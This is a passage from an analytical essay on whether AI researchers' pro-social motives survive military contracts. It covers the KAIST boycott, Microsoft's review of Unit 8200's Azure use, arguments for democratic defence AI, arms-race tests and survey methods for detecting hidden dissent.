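In an appendix, he suggested that employees might be "veto players", people whose agreement is needed for the situation to change. On this account, widespread military AI work needed the consent of the government, company managers and employees, and many employees were withholding theirs. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with eight companies are hard to reconcile with such a veto. At Google, at least, managers signed despite written objections from hundreds of staff. Either employees had lost their veto by then, or they had never had one and managers gave way in 2018 only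 because it was convenient.

More recent work describes workers in a weaker position. Sum and colleagues' interviewees spoke of repeated layoffs, retaliation against organisers and managers who could monitor their messages. At one company, the union dissolved after the employer offered everyone money to leave and most accepted. Many who took the money later struggled to find work that paid as well, and some interviewees, including engineers, had been unemployed for over a year. One organiser wanted to ask colleagues who planned to leave instead of joining the union, "But where are you going to go?"

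These findings apply poorly to leading AI researchers. Sum and colleagues deliberately recruited organisers, and their sample included customer support and logistics workers, some of whom earned about $30,000 a year. A famous AI scientist can still move to a rival laboratory within weeks. The power that Belfield described has probably become more concentrated, so that a few such scientists keep most of it and ordinary engineers have less.

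In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) observes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened while big AI companies are doing more military work. Reis draws on reports from outside the academic literature and presents the evidence cautiously. Even if the trend is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Researchers may care less than they did in 2018, or they may care as much but have more to lose by showing it. In *Design Concept*, Reis (2026) proposes a workplace discussion tool, partly on the assumption that technology workers may want to do good but find that raising the subject at work harms them socially. Because this is an assumption, it is not evidence for the second explanation.

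### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean university, opened a defence AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part. A Hanwha official listed four priorities: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object tracking. Jun described the project as "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms".

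Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST about the centre in early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018). On 4 April he and more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, announced a boycott. In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they promised not to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

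KAIST responded within hours, as Taipei Times (2018) reported. Shin said the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would not research autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. Walsh called these "two significant concessions", though he wondered how anyone could control a submarine underwater and out of contact. The signatories ended the boycott on 9 April.

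The protest almost certainly caused the statement. Walsh had waited about a month for a satisfactory answer, and one arrived on the day the boycott became public. KAIST was also visibly worried about its reputation. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reports that it removed the news of the centre's opening from its website and began describing Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm".

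There is little sign that the protest changed the research. KAIST told reporters that it would continue working with Hanwha and would not stop its defence projects. The four tasks it named after the boycott began were the same four Hanwha had listed in February. The partnership also lasted. Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* reports that Hanwha Systems agreed on joint research and recruitment with KAIST's graduate school of AI in August 2020. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development* lists KAIST among the partners in a 2025 agreement on defence AI that covers help with choosing weapons in air defence.

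KAIST may never have planned to build the weapons that the boycott opposed. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the organisers' closing press release, which linked the centre to weapons that would "search for and eliminate targets without human control". Jun's article uses that phrase to describe AI weapons in general, and none of the centre's four tasks is to build such a weapon, though navigation and object tracking could be used in one. The boycott secured a public promise that critics could later hold KAIST to, but no inspections to check whether KAIST kept it.

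The signatories gave up very little, since the boycott lasted five days and none of them worked for KAIST. Their action is modest evidence that their motives were strong. It is better evidence for the reply about scarce talent, because KAIST could not easily have found other collaborators to match Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's staff faced a harder task because they were challenging their own employer. In a May statement, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that employees and the public had raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of its technology. After interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, it reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its AI or cloud services to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

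On 6 August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. According to Tech Times, they had obtained leaked Microsoft documents and spoken to 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August. Protests followed at its American headquarters and at a European data centre, and No Azure for Apartheid, a worker-led campaign, demanded that Microsoft end all ties with the Israeli military.

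On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith also said Microsoft would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel, so the protesters got far less than they had asked for.

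Staff protest alone does not explain the decision. Microsoft had already heard its employees' concerns by May and had rejected the central accusation. The published evidence changed between May and September. In an account republished in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Guardian attributes the decision directly to its own investigation. A newspaper has an interest in claiming credit, but Smith independently thanked the Guardian and wrote that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

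Investors were also pressuring Microsoft, and storing the recordings in the Netherlands and Ireland might have exposed it to European regulators. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* notes this legal risk in connection with the later departure of the subsidiary's head. Any of these pressures may have made executives take the published evidence more seriously.

Yet some of that evidence came from inside Microsoft. The people who leaked documents or talked to reporters were using voice in Hirschman's sense, and without them the Guardian would have had a weaker story. Their names and reasons are unknown, so they may not have been engineers or acted out of concern for Palestinians. Most likely, insiders and Israeli sources supplied the facts, journalists made them hard to dismiss, and the protests made it harder for Microsoft to do nothing.

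The effect on the people under surveillance is less certain. According to the Irish Examiner, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon taking Microsoft's place would fit the replaceability argument, applied to companies. Lawfare is more hopeful, arguing that governments now depend so heavily on technology companies that a company can limit a state's surveillance by cutting off a service. Both could be true, since moving a huge archive takes effort even when another supplier is willing to hold it.

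### Does a motive matter if it changes nothing?

It made no difference to people whose phone calls ended up in that archive whether the engineers who maintained it wished them well. A critic can fairly say that the view defended here protects researchers' reputations and helps nobody else. Sincere researchers may even make things worse, because a laboratory full of people who visibly want to help humanity will recruit and win public trust more easily.

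The critic is right about the people affected, and persistent motives do not excuse researchers from asking what their work is for. But whether the motives persist affects what could be done next. Better information, protection for people who leak evidence of abuse, and secure visas should produce more resistance if researchers care but lack power, and very little if they have stopped caring. The Microsoft case slightly favours the first possibility, since some staff risked their jobs to protest.

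Defenders of this view must also accept that a researcher who would never object, however safe and easy objecting became, does not really have the motive. Microsoft has since created an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns about how customers use its technology, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). If employees trust the channel and still hardly use it, fear will no longer be a good explanation for their silence.

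## The case that defence work can itself be pro-social

Many people in AI reject the assumption, shared by both explanations so far, that a researcher with good motives would want to prevent a military contract. Armed forces protect people as well as kill them, so a researcher who improves an army's software may want the same thing for the world as a colleague who petitions against such work. Whether the researcher is right depends partly on facts about war and rival states, which supporters of defence work often take for granted.

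### Democracies need capable defence

When Google revised its AI Principles in February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at the company, explained the change in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions, and that governments and standards bodies now published common principles for it. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, in which they believed "democracies should lead", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They wanted companies and governments with these values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

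The post never mentions weapons, which leaves a gap in its argument. A democracy can lead the world in AI while one of its companies stays out of weapons, as Google promised to do in 2018. To justify dropping that promise, Hassabis and Manyika would also have had to show that democracies need a military lead and need Google's help to get it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the technology's benefits with countries that support the coalition. He later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and mass propaganda. He considered fully autonomous weapons a harder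 case, because they could help defend a democracy but could also be abused.

Ukraine provides the best recent evidence that defence work can be pro-social. Its forces largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars, sinking or damaging warships worth hundreds of millions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave this example in an October 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. An engineer who worked on those boats helped a democracy resist an invasion. But Scharre noted that people still control most of Ukraine's drones remotely, so the example better supports work on cheap unmanned weapons than work on AI.

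Pacifists reject this argument because they believe killing in war is wrong even in self-defence. If they are right, no fact about Russia or China could make work on a weapon pro-social. Supporters of defence answer that a country without weapons leaves all its people defenceless against an invader, including those who never agreed to pacifism. Evidence about AI cannot settle this moral disagreement.

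Other critics, including some from the military, accept national defence but not every use of AI in it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, ran Project Maven when Google's employees protested against it. In February 2026 he said publicly that he sympathised more with Anthropic's position than he had with Google's in 2018, and that large language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons. He objects to using an unreliable tool for a particular job, but he still wants the armed forces to have AI.

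It is harder to know what a researcher should do if their own government acts unlawfully. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that political leaders are responsible for starting an unjust war and soldiers only for how they fight it. Jeff McMahan replied in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even if they obey the rules of war. An engineer who agrees with Walzer can leave the decision to go to war to elected politicians, but one who agrees with McMahan has to judge whether the war is just. That engineer has less excuse than a conscript for judging wrongly, because an engineer can resign without facing a court martial.

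Engineers usually have to make this judgement years in advance, without knowing which war their work will serve or who will be in power. An "all lawful uses" clause gives them little protection, because the government's lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. Hassabis and Manyika limited their argument to governments "sharing these values", but they did not say who at Google would decide that a government no longer shared them, or what the company would do then.

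### An adversary will build it anyway

In 2019, Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said he did not want a future in which America's potential adversaries had a fully AI-enabled force and America did not. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military, believes this is already happening. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes his claim that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China, a loss he blames on regulation and bureaucracy.

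The argument works only if the adversary would build a new weapon whatever the other side did. Suppose a country values neither side having the weapon at 0, both having it at −2, only the adversary having it at −5 and only the country itself having it at 1. If the adversary is 90% likely to build the weapon when the country does, building has an expected value of 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = −1.7.

Abstaining is worth −5 multiplied by the chance that the adversary builds the weapon anyway. If that chance is also 90%, abstaining is worth −4.5, and building is clearly better. If it is only 20%, abstaining is worth −1 and is better. The two options are equal at 34%. The numbers are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to point out that the adversary is building the weapon now, because it may be doing so out of fear of the other side.

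Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre gives the example of Germany, which became interested in chemical weapons before and during the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

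Few engineers at American laboratories can know what China would do if the United States held back. Scharre often hears in Washington that China will automate its forces more readily because an authoritarian government does not trust its own people. But current and former Chinese officers tell him they are sceptical about AI and want to keep humans supervising it. He still worries that China's military might take more risks to catch up, or deploy an unreliable drone because its leaders had ordered it to. The officers may also be more cautious when talking to a foreign analyst than they would be in a war.

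### Better weapons may spare civilians

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued on humanitarian grounds that military robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. Robots have none of these emotions, and because they don't need to protect themselves, they can hold their fire until they are surer of the target. The US Army funded some of Arkin's research on the subject, which gives readers a reason to check his argument.

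For this argument to hold, a more accurate weapon also has to lead to fewer deaths in practice. If a new system halves civilian deaths per strike, but commanders order three times as many strikes because each seems more acceptable, total civilian deaths rise by half. The Brennan Center raises a related worry that AI could desensitise soldiers to killing by reducing people to points on a screen.

Scharre doubts that machines can match human judgement in unfamiliar situations, because AI often performs badly on cases unlike those in its training data. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported in 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, so he did not report the warning as an attack. No machine could have learned this from examples of real attacks, because no such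 attack had ever happened.

A scientist who wants to protect civilians has a better case for working on missile defence than on software that selects people as targets. Since at least the 1980s, navies and armies have had systems that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles that arrive too fast for people to stop. Even these systems have killed the wrong people. The American Patriot system was involved in several friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Both interceptors and targeting software therefore need a good deal of testing.

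### Reform from the inside

If an army is going to use AI whatever scientists do, conscientious people may achieve more by helping it than by leaving the work to colleagues who care less. Scharre's team, for example, wrote a policy requiring that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Critics find that wording too vague, but somebody was going to write the policy, and his team could at least make it require human judgement.

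A careful engineer could do a lot of good in defence work. Scharre recounts that the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, were under pressure to keep to the schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. An engineer who got the other 70 tests done might have saved those lives, and people can think that worth doing without approving of a particular war.

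However, the argument works only if managers listen. The manager of the V-22 programme later conceded that meeting a funding deadline mattered more than finishing the tests. Turner says he never got an assessment of his draft terms at DeepMind. Classified work adds another obstacle, because engineers without a security clearance may never learn how an army uses their model.

People who stay to do good can also use that argument to justify staying whatever happens. They can treat any concession they win as proof that they were right to stay, and any defeat as a sign that they are needed even more. Someone who means the argument seriously could decide in advance what they hope to change, by when, and what would make them leave. Schneider and colleagues' experiment offers some support for staying, since workers who took the immoral job often paid to reduce its harm. But those workers could reduce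 the harm just by paying, whereas an engineer usually has to persuade someone.

### Is there an arms race?

Defence work seems more urgent if the United States and China are in an arms race. Scharre, who wants the American military to adopt AI, has denied for years that they are. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he applied a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, countries are in an arms race only if they increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and do so because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at above 10%, sometimes as high as 25%.

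Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, such as roughly comparable capabilities, but not the one on spending. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget. In the 2025 interview, he told 80,000 Hours that the share was about 1% and that this was "not even a priority", relying on a Bloomberg estimate that was a couple of years old.

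Scharre believes that the United States and China are competing over adoption, meaning how well their armed forces learn to use AI. American laboratories may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but he puts the US military at least five years behind the laboratories, so their lead makes little difference to the military. If he is right, a scientist who makes the best model slightly better contributes little to national defence, and may contribute less than an engineer who gets an older model working reliably in an army's supply system.

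The Pentagon's plans now exceed Scharre's figures. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) would increase total military spending by about 42%. It includes $53.6 billion for what the department calls drone dominance and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, puts the request for AI and joint command and control at $58.5 billion, about 4% of the total. Funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion in a single year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

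These sums cover a lot of hardware as well as AI, and Congress has to approve them. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy in a separate $350 billion package, which the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reports that the House's defence policy bill left that package out. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*.

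Even if Congress approved the whole request, the American increase alone would not meet Wallace's test, which requires a second country. China announced a 7.2% increase in its defence budget for 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold, and it does not publish a figure for military AI. It is unclear how much of the American increase is a response to China. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify higher spending, but the Department of War's presentation also gives a domestic reason, promising hundreds of thousands of jobs. The American plans look like one side of an arms race, but there is no comparable evidence for China.

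A spending test can also miss the most important danger, because armies may compete over speed without spending much more. Each may hand decisions to machines because it fears the other will react faster. Scharre calls this an arms race in speed and thinks it could push humans out of decisions about force even if no commander wanted that. An engineer who helps one side react faster may therefore leave both sides less safe.

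Talk of an AI race can do damage even if there isn't one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that race rhetoric could make governments feel insecure, discourage them from cooperating and help start the race it describes. Scharre argued similarly in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe AI. Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* accuses Amodei of encouraging this perception by presenting limits on chip exports as a way for America to win.

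Supporters of democratic defence can answer that a real threat does not go away because people stop talking about it. That is true, but anyone who cites the race as a reason for defence work should therefore be able to give evidence of it. If they have exaggerated the race, they may be adding to the danger they want to prevent.

### Sincere and convenient changes of mind

Someone who sincerely believes that democracies need military AI will say much the same as someone who wants a contract and needs a respectable reason for it. The argument has also become more popular as investment has grown. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…* (Bego, 2026) describes a boom in defence technology alongside the rise of "patriotic tech". *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) had earlier surveyed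 business decision-makers at AI firms and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting rules. It studied firms' decisions, not the motives of their scientists.

Views are better evidence of sincerity if a person held them before there was a contract to win. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, only the month before Anthropic announced a partnership to supply American defence and intelligence agencies, so the timing proves little. He later gave stronger evidence by applying the limits in his argument even when Anthropic lost Pentagon business over its red lines.

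Hassabis's record is harder to interpret. He signed the pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018 and co-wrote the post defending Google's new principles in 2025. If he sincerely changed his mind, rivalry with China is an unlikely reason, because Pentagon officials were already discussing a possible AI arms race in 2018. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would be a more plausible one, but the post does not mention it. He may also never have changed his mind about autonomous weapons, since the post endorses national security work but does not endorse such weapons.

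In the same month as the post, Hassabis told Axios that AI development "has to be international" because otherwise "you'll get nations competing" (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). In July 2026, according to Semafor, he called for government oversight and, if major risks emerged, a coordinated slowdown among the leading laboratories. These statements are consistent with disliking the race but preferring that democracies win it. They also required little sacrifice, since Google was trying to catch up, and a company that is behind loses less from a slowdown than its rivals do.

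## What evidence could tell the views apart

Hassabis's record fits all three views, and so does most of what outsiders know about other researchers. Evidence helps to choose between the views only if it is more likely under one than under the others. A signed military contract doesn't help, because it is likely under all three.

### Where the views part

When a scientist stops criticising military work, pressure may have changed the scientist's motives or only their behaviour. If only the behaviour has changed, the criticism should return once speaking becomes safe, but it won't if years of self-justification have worn the motive away. People who think defence work can be pro-social will add that the scientist may still want to benefit humanity and now believe that armed forces help to do so.

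The views also differ on whether researchers can influence their institutions. People who believe that researchers' motives persist have to say that researchers have little influence, because otherwise each new contract would be evidence that they were insincere. The hope of reforming military AI from the inside, however, depends on engineers having at least some influence.

Another dispute is whether executives who drop a restriction have changed their minds about what is right or only about what they can afford. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* argues that AI companies gave up their limits on military work after Donald Trump's election victory because consumers' payments could not cover the cost of building large models. That explanation is doubtful for the biggest laboratories, because the Pentagon agreements of 2025 were small for them. But a sincere change of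 judgement should also leave evidence, such as internal arguments about Ukraine from before anyone offered a contract.

The views differ on whether competition leaves any real choice. If it doesn't, companies facing the same demand should all give in, whatever their staff and leaders believe. Supporters of defence work usually accept that a company could refuse, but think refusing would be a mistake.

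More than one view can be true of the same person. A researcher may think that democracies need military AI and still be too frightened to object to a particular contract. A similar point applies to process tracing, the method of testing explanations of a single case against detailed evidence of how events unfolded. The political scientist David Collier had treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but in a 2019 note to his article on the method, he endorsed later work showing that they need not be. It therefore makes more sense to ask how many researchers each view fits than which view is correct.

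### What each view predicts

| Evidence | If pressure overrides motives | If motives persist but researchers lack power | If defence work can be pro-social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions | Many signatures while signing is safe, few once it carries a cost | Opposition stays high in anonymous polls even when public signatures fall | Few signatures against all defence work, more against particular uses |
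| Resignations | Rare, and mostly by people with good offers elsewhere | Some at real cost, with many objectors unable to afford to leave | Some over reckless or unlawful uses, few over defence itself |
| Differences among firms under equal pressure | Small, or explained by how much each firm can afford to lose | Larger where staff have more say | Follow leaders' judgements about which uses protect people |
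| Timing of policy changes | Soon after a threat, a large offer or a rival's move | After a decision at the top, with no matching shift in staff opinion | After a war or new evidence about a threat, sometimes before there is money in it |
| Conduct once pressure eases | Restrictions return, unless people have come to believe their own excuses | Staff object more openly, but policy changes only if they gain power | Defence work continues even when it pays badly |

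The most informative evidence would be how researchers act once military and arms-race pressure has gone, but there is little of it so far because military demand for AI is still growing. The timing of policy changes is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave executives a moral reason to reconsider defence work, and it also gave governments a reason to spend more on it. If a company changed its policy soon afterwards, either the moral reason or the extra spending could explain the change.

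Resignations can also be ambiguous evidence, since a person can resign over a military contract without rejecting military work. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, left in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her view that "AI has an important role in national security". She objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. In AFP's *OpenAI Senior Robotics Exec Resigns Over Pentagon Deal* she calls this "a governance concern first and foremost". Her departure is good evidence that she took certain limits seriously, but it is at least as consistent with the view that defence work can be pro-social as with the other views.

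### How much a petition or a resignation proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose 1,000 researchers all say that they work for the good of humanity and that a new military contract would betray it. The motive guides what 500 of them do, and the other 500 only profess it. An outsider who picks one at random has a 50% chance of picking someone the motive guides. The percentages below are invented, but they show how acts that require little sacrifice differ as evidence from acts that require a lot.

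| What the researcher does | Probability if the motive guides action | Probability if the researcher only professes it | Resulting chance that the motive guides action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a petition | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Resigns at a cost | 5% | 0.2% | about 96% |
| Does not resign | 95% | 99.8% | about 49% |

Of the 500 people whose motive guides them, 300 sign the petition, and so do 200 of the others. A signature therefore raises the chance that a person's motive guides them from 50% to 60% (300 of the 500 signers). Only 26 people resign, but 25 of them have a motive that guides them, which gives the 96%. Of the 974 who stay, 475 (about 49%) still have a motive that guides them.

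A resignation is strong evidence of sincere motives because insincere people hardly ever resign, though most sincere people don't either. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls this kind of evidence a "smoking gun". Finding it strongly supports a hypothesis, but not finding it weakens the hypothesis only somewhat. A petition signature is closer to what he calls a "straw in the wind", which is relevant but far from conclusive.

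By the same arithmetic, silence usually proves little, because it is informative only about people who would probably have spoken or left if they cared. If half of the sincere researchers in the example would have resigned, staying would cut the chance that a researcher is sincere from 50% to about 33%. Turner's complaint in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he had watched "powerful ethicists and institutions choose silence" therefore counts most against those who had little to lose by speaking.

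### What can distort the evidence

Reports of a protest often give the number of people who took part but not the number who could have. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* gives both, reporting that the nearly 200 people who signed the 2024 letter were around 5% of DeepMind's workforce. That is a lot of people for a company to ignore, but the letter doesn't show what the other 95% thought. The 2026 letter had more than 600 signatures, but they came from across Google. Without a separate count for DeepMind, we can't tell whether, or by how much, the share of objectors there had grown.

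People also leave for several reasons at once. Liguori began to doubt her place at the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel. Biddle reported that the day after Google announced its Pentagon agreement, she stopped working and used sick leave and holiday. She did not resign until October, and her letter also argued that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would be "a net evil". The Pentagon contract was clearly one of her reasons, but nobody can say whether she would have left over it alone. Kirsch objected that Google's oversight was inadequate and, Mint reported, that current models were "not robust enough" for classified military use. Someone who strongly supports national defence could share both objections.

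*Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) quotes Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, as saying that he admired the Google protesters but that "they can afford to have whatever position they want" on their salaries. Chell sells AI-guided drones for defence and has an obvious interest in playing down their stand, but he is right that resigning is easier for a rich person. If it were easy enough that 10% of sincere researchers and 2% of insincere ones did it, a resignation would raise the chance of sincerity to 83%, not 96%. But a highly paid researcher may also give up a large sum in future salary and shares. To judge the sacrifice, an outsider would need to know the researcher's savings, unpaid shares and other job offers.

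Some former employees cannot speak freely. In October 2026 Kirsch published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed with Google in 2024, which he said "forbids any criticism forever". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that other British staff then found the same clause in their contracts. A Google executive told employees the company would not enforce it against people who left. Google later said it had removed the part that made the clause permanent for new hires, but it left existing contracts unchanged.

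British law already voids such terms where they would prevent a protected disclosure, which is a public-interest report of wrongdoing such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. An employee who merely thinks a lawful contract is immoral may not qualify. One worker doubted that Google could enforce the ban and suspected that it was meant to intimidate people, which a clause can do even if it never reaches a court.

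Research on American employers suggests that non-disclosure agreements hide criticism. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers. California, New Jersey and Illinois had passed laws to stop firms from using these agreements to conceal illegal conduct at work. After the laws changed, the average rating in industries where the agreements were common fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers hid less about who they were, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Those laws covered illegal treatment of workers, so the effect may differ in size for complaints about military contracts.

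Staff may stay quiet out of fear even where no clause applies. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* reports that current and former Google employees told the BBC that speaking publicly about military work could put their careers at risk. Google replied that its policies prohibit retaliation. Even if Google keeps its word, fear of retaliation could plausibly keep staff silent.

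A public stand can also bring rewards. Someone who resigns publicly may gain press attention and a reputation for integrity, and a company that refuses a contract may attract customers and recruits. Executives notice how such decisions look. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's rush to reach a deal had seemed "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's head of robotics resigns over company's deal with Pentagon*.

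Schneider and colleagues built this concern for appearances into their experiments by showing participants each other's photographs and job choices. Some of the people who avoided the immoral job may therefore have done so mainly to look good, though few participants would have recognised each other. A sacrifice made in secret would be better evidence of a pro-social motive, but such sacrifices are very hard for researchers to study.

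### Studies that would help

Investigators could survey the same AI researchers anonymously every year, before and after their employers take on military work, and keep surveying those who leave. Following individuals can separate researchers changing their minds from changes in who works for these employers, which is not possible with a new sample each year.

The sociologist Erin Cech used this method on engineering students in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), which tracked four beliefs about public welfare, including how much it matters to understand the consequences of technology. The study followed 326 students, according to a summary by Glessmer (2025). They answered questions once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation (EdTech Magazine, 2013). On average, they left engineering education less committed to public welfare than when they entered.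 Cech linked the decline partly to the culture of their programmes, which suggests that a technical environment can weaken pro-social beliefs without military involvement.

A similar survey of AI researchers would need a comparison group, since people may lose some idealism in their twenties in any job. It would also have to distinguish self-justification from a sincere change of mind. One way would be to randomly assign Google's staff to be asked about either a defence contract at Google or the same contract at a rival. Staff who have sincerely come to believe in defence work should approve of either contract, while those excusing their employer should approve more of Google's.

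Staff may not answer honestly if they don't trust a survey's anonymity. A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the people running the survey. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see a list of harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "My employer should not do classified military work". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive one.

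Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid support or secret dissent?*, ran a list experiment with an online sample of 3,000 Russians during the invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 71% said they supported the war, compared with an estimated 61% in the list experiment. Some people were evidently hiding their opinions, but most of the support did not come from fear of answering honestly.

Some people at an AI laboratory may hide opposition to the military from their managers, and others may hide support for it from disapproving colleagues. The main difficulty is sample size. If 500 people answered each version, and their counts typically varied by about one statement, the estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. A gap as large as the one in Russia could then be due to chance, and few laboratories have enough researchers to narrow the margin much.

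Another technique gives people deniability by altering some of their answers. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tried it in a phone survey of workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The survey automatically recorded a random share of "no" answers as complaints, so a manager who saw a complaint could not be sure the worker had made one. If a survey turns 20% of "no" answers into "yes" and 44% of the recorded answers are "yes", the share of people who actually answered "yes" is (44 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 30%.

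With this protection, reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from the 1.5% found by direct questions, and reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45% from 9.9%. Direct questions had therefore missed most of the physical harassment that workers were willing to report with it. If protection made AI staff similarly more open about military contracts, the case that motives persist under fear would be much stronger. However, the manufacturer's managers wanted to learn about the problem, as VoxDev notes, while an AI company may prefer not to know.

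Pay gives a different kind of evidence, because it shows what employers have to offer to get people to do the work. Schneider and colleagues found that wages were higher in Swiss industries with a poor moral reputation. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived immorality (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings typically spread) went with hourly wages 7% to 15% higher, depending on how they chose and rated the industries. Differences they did not measure could explain part of the gap.

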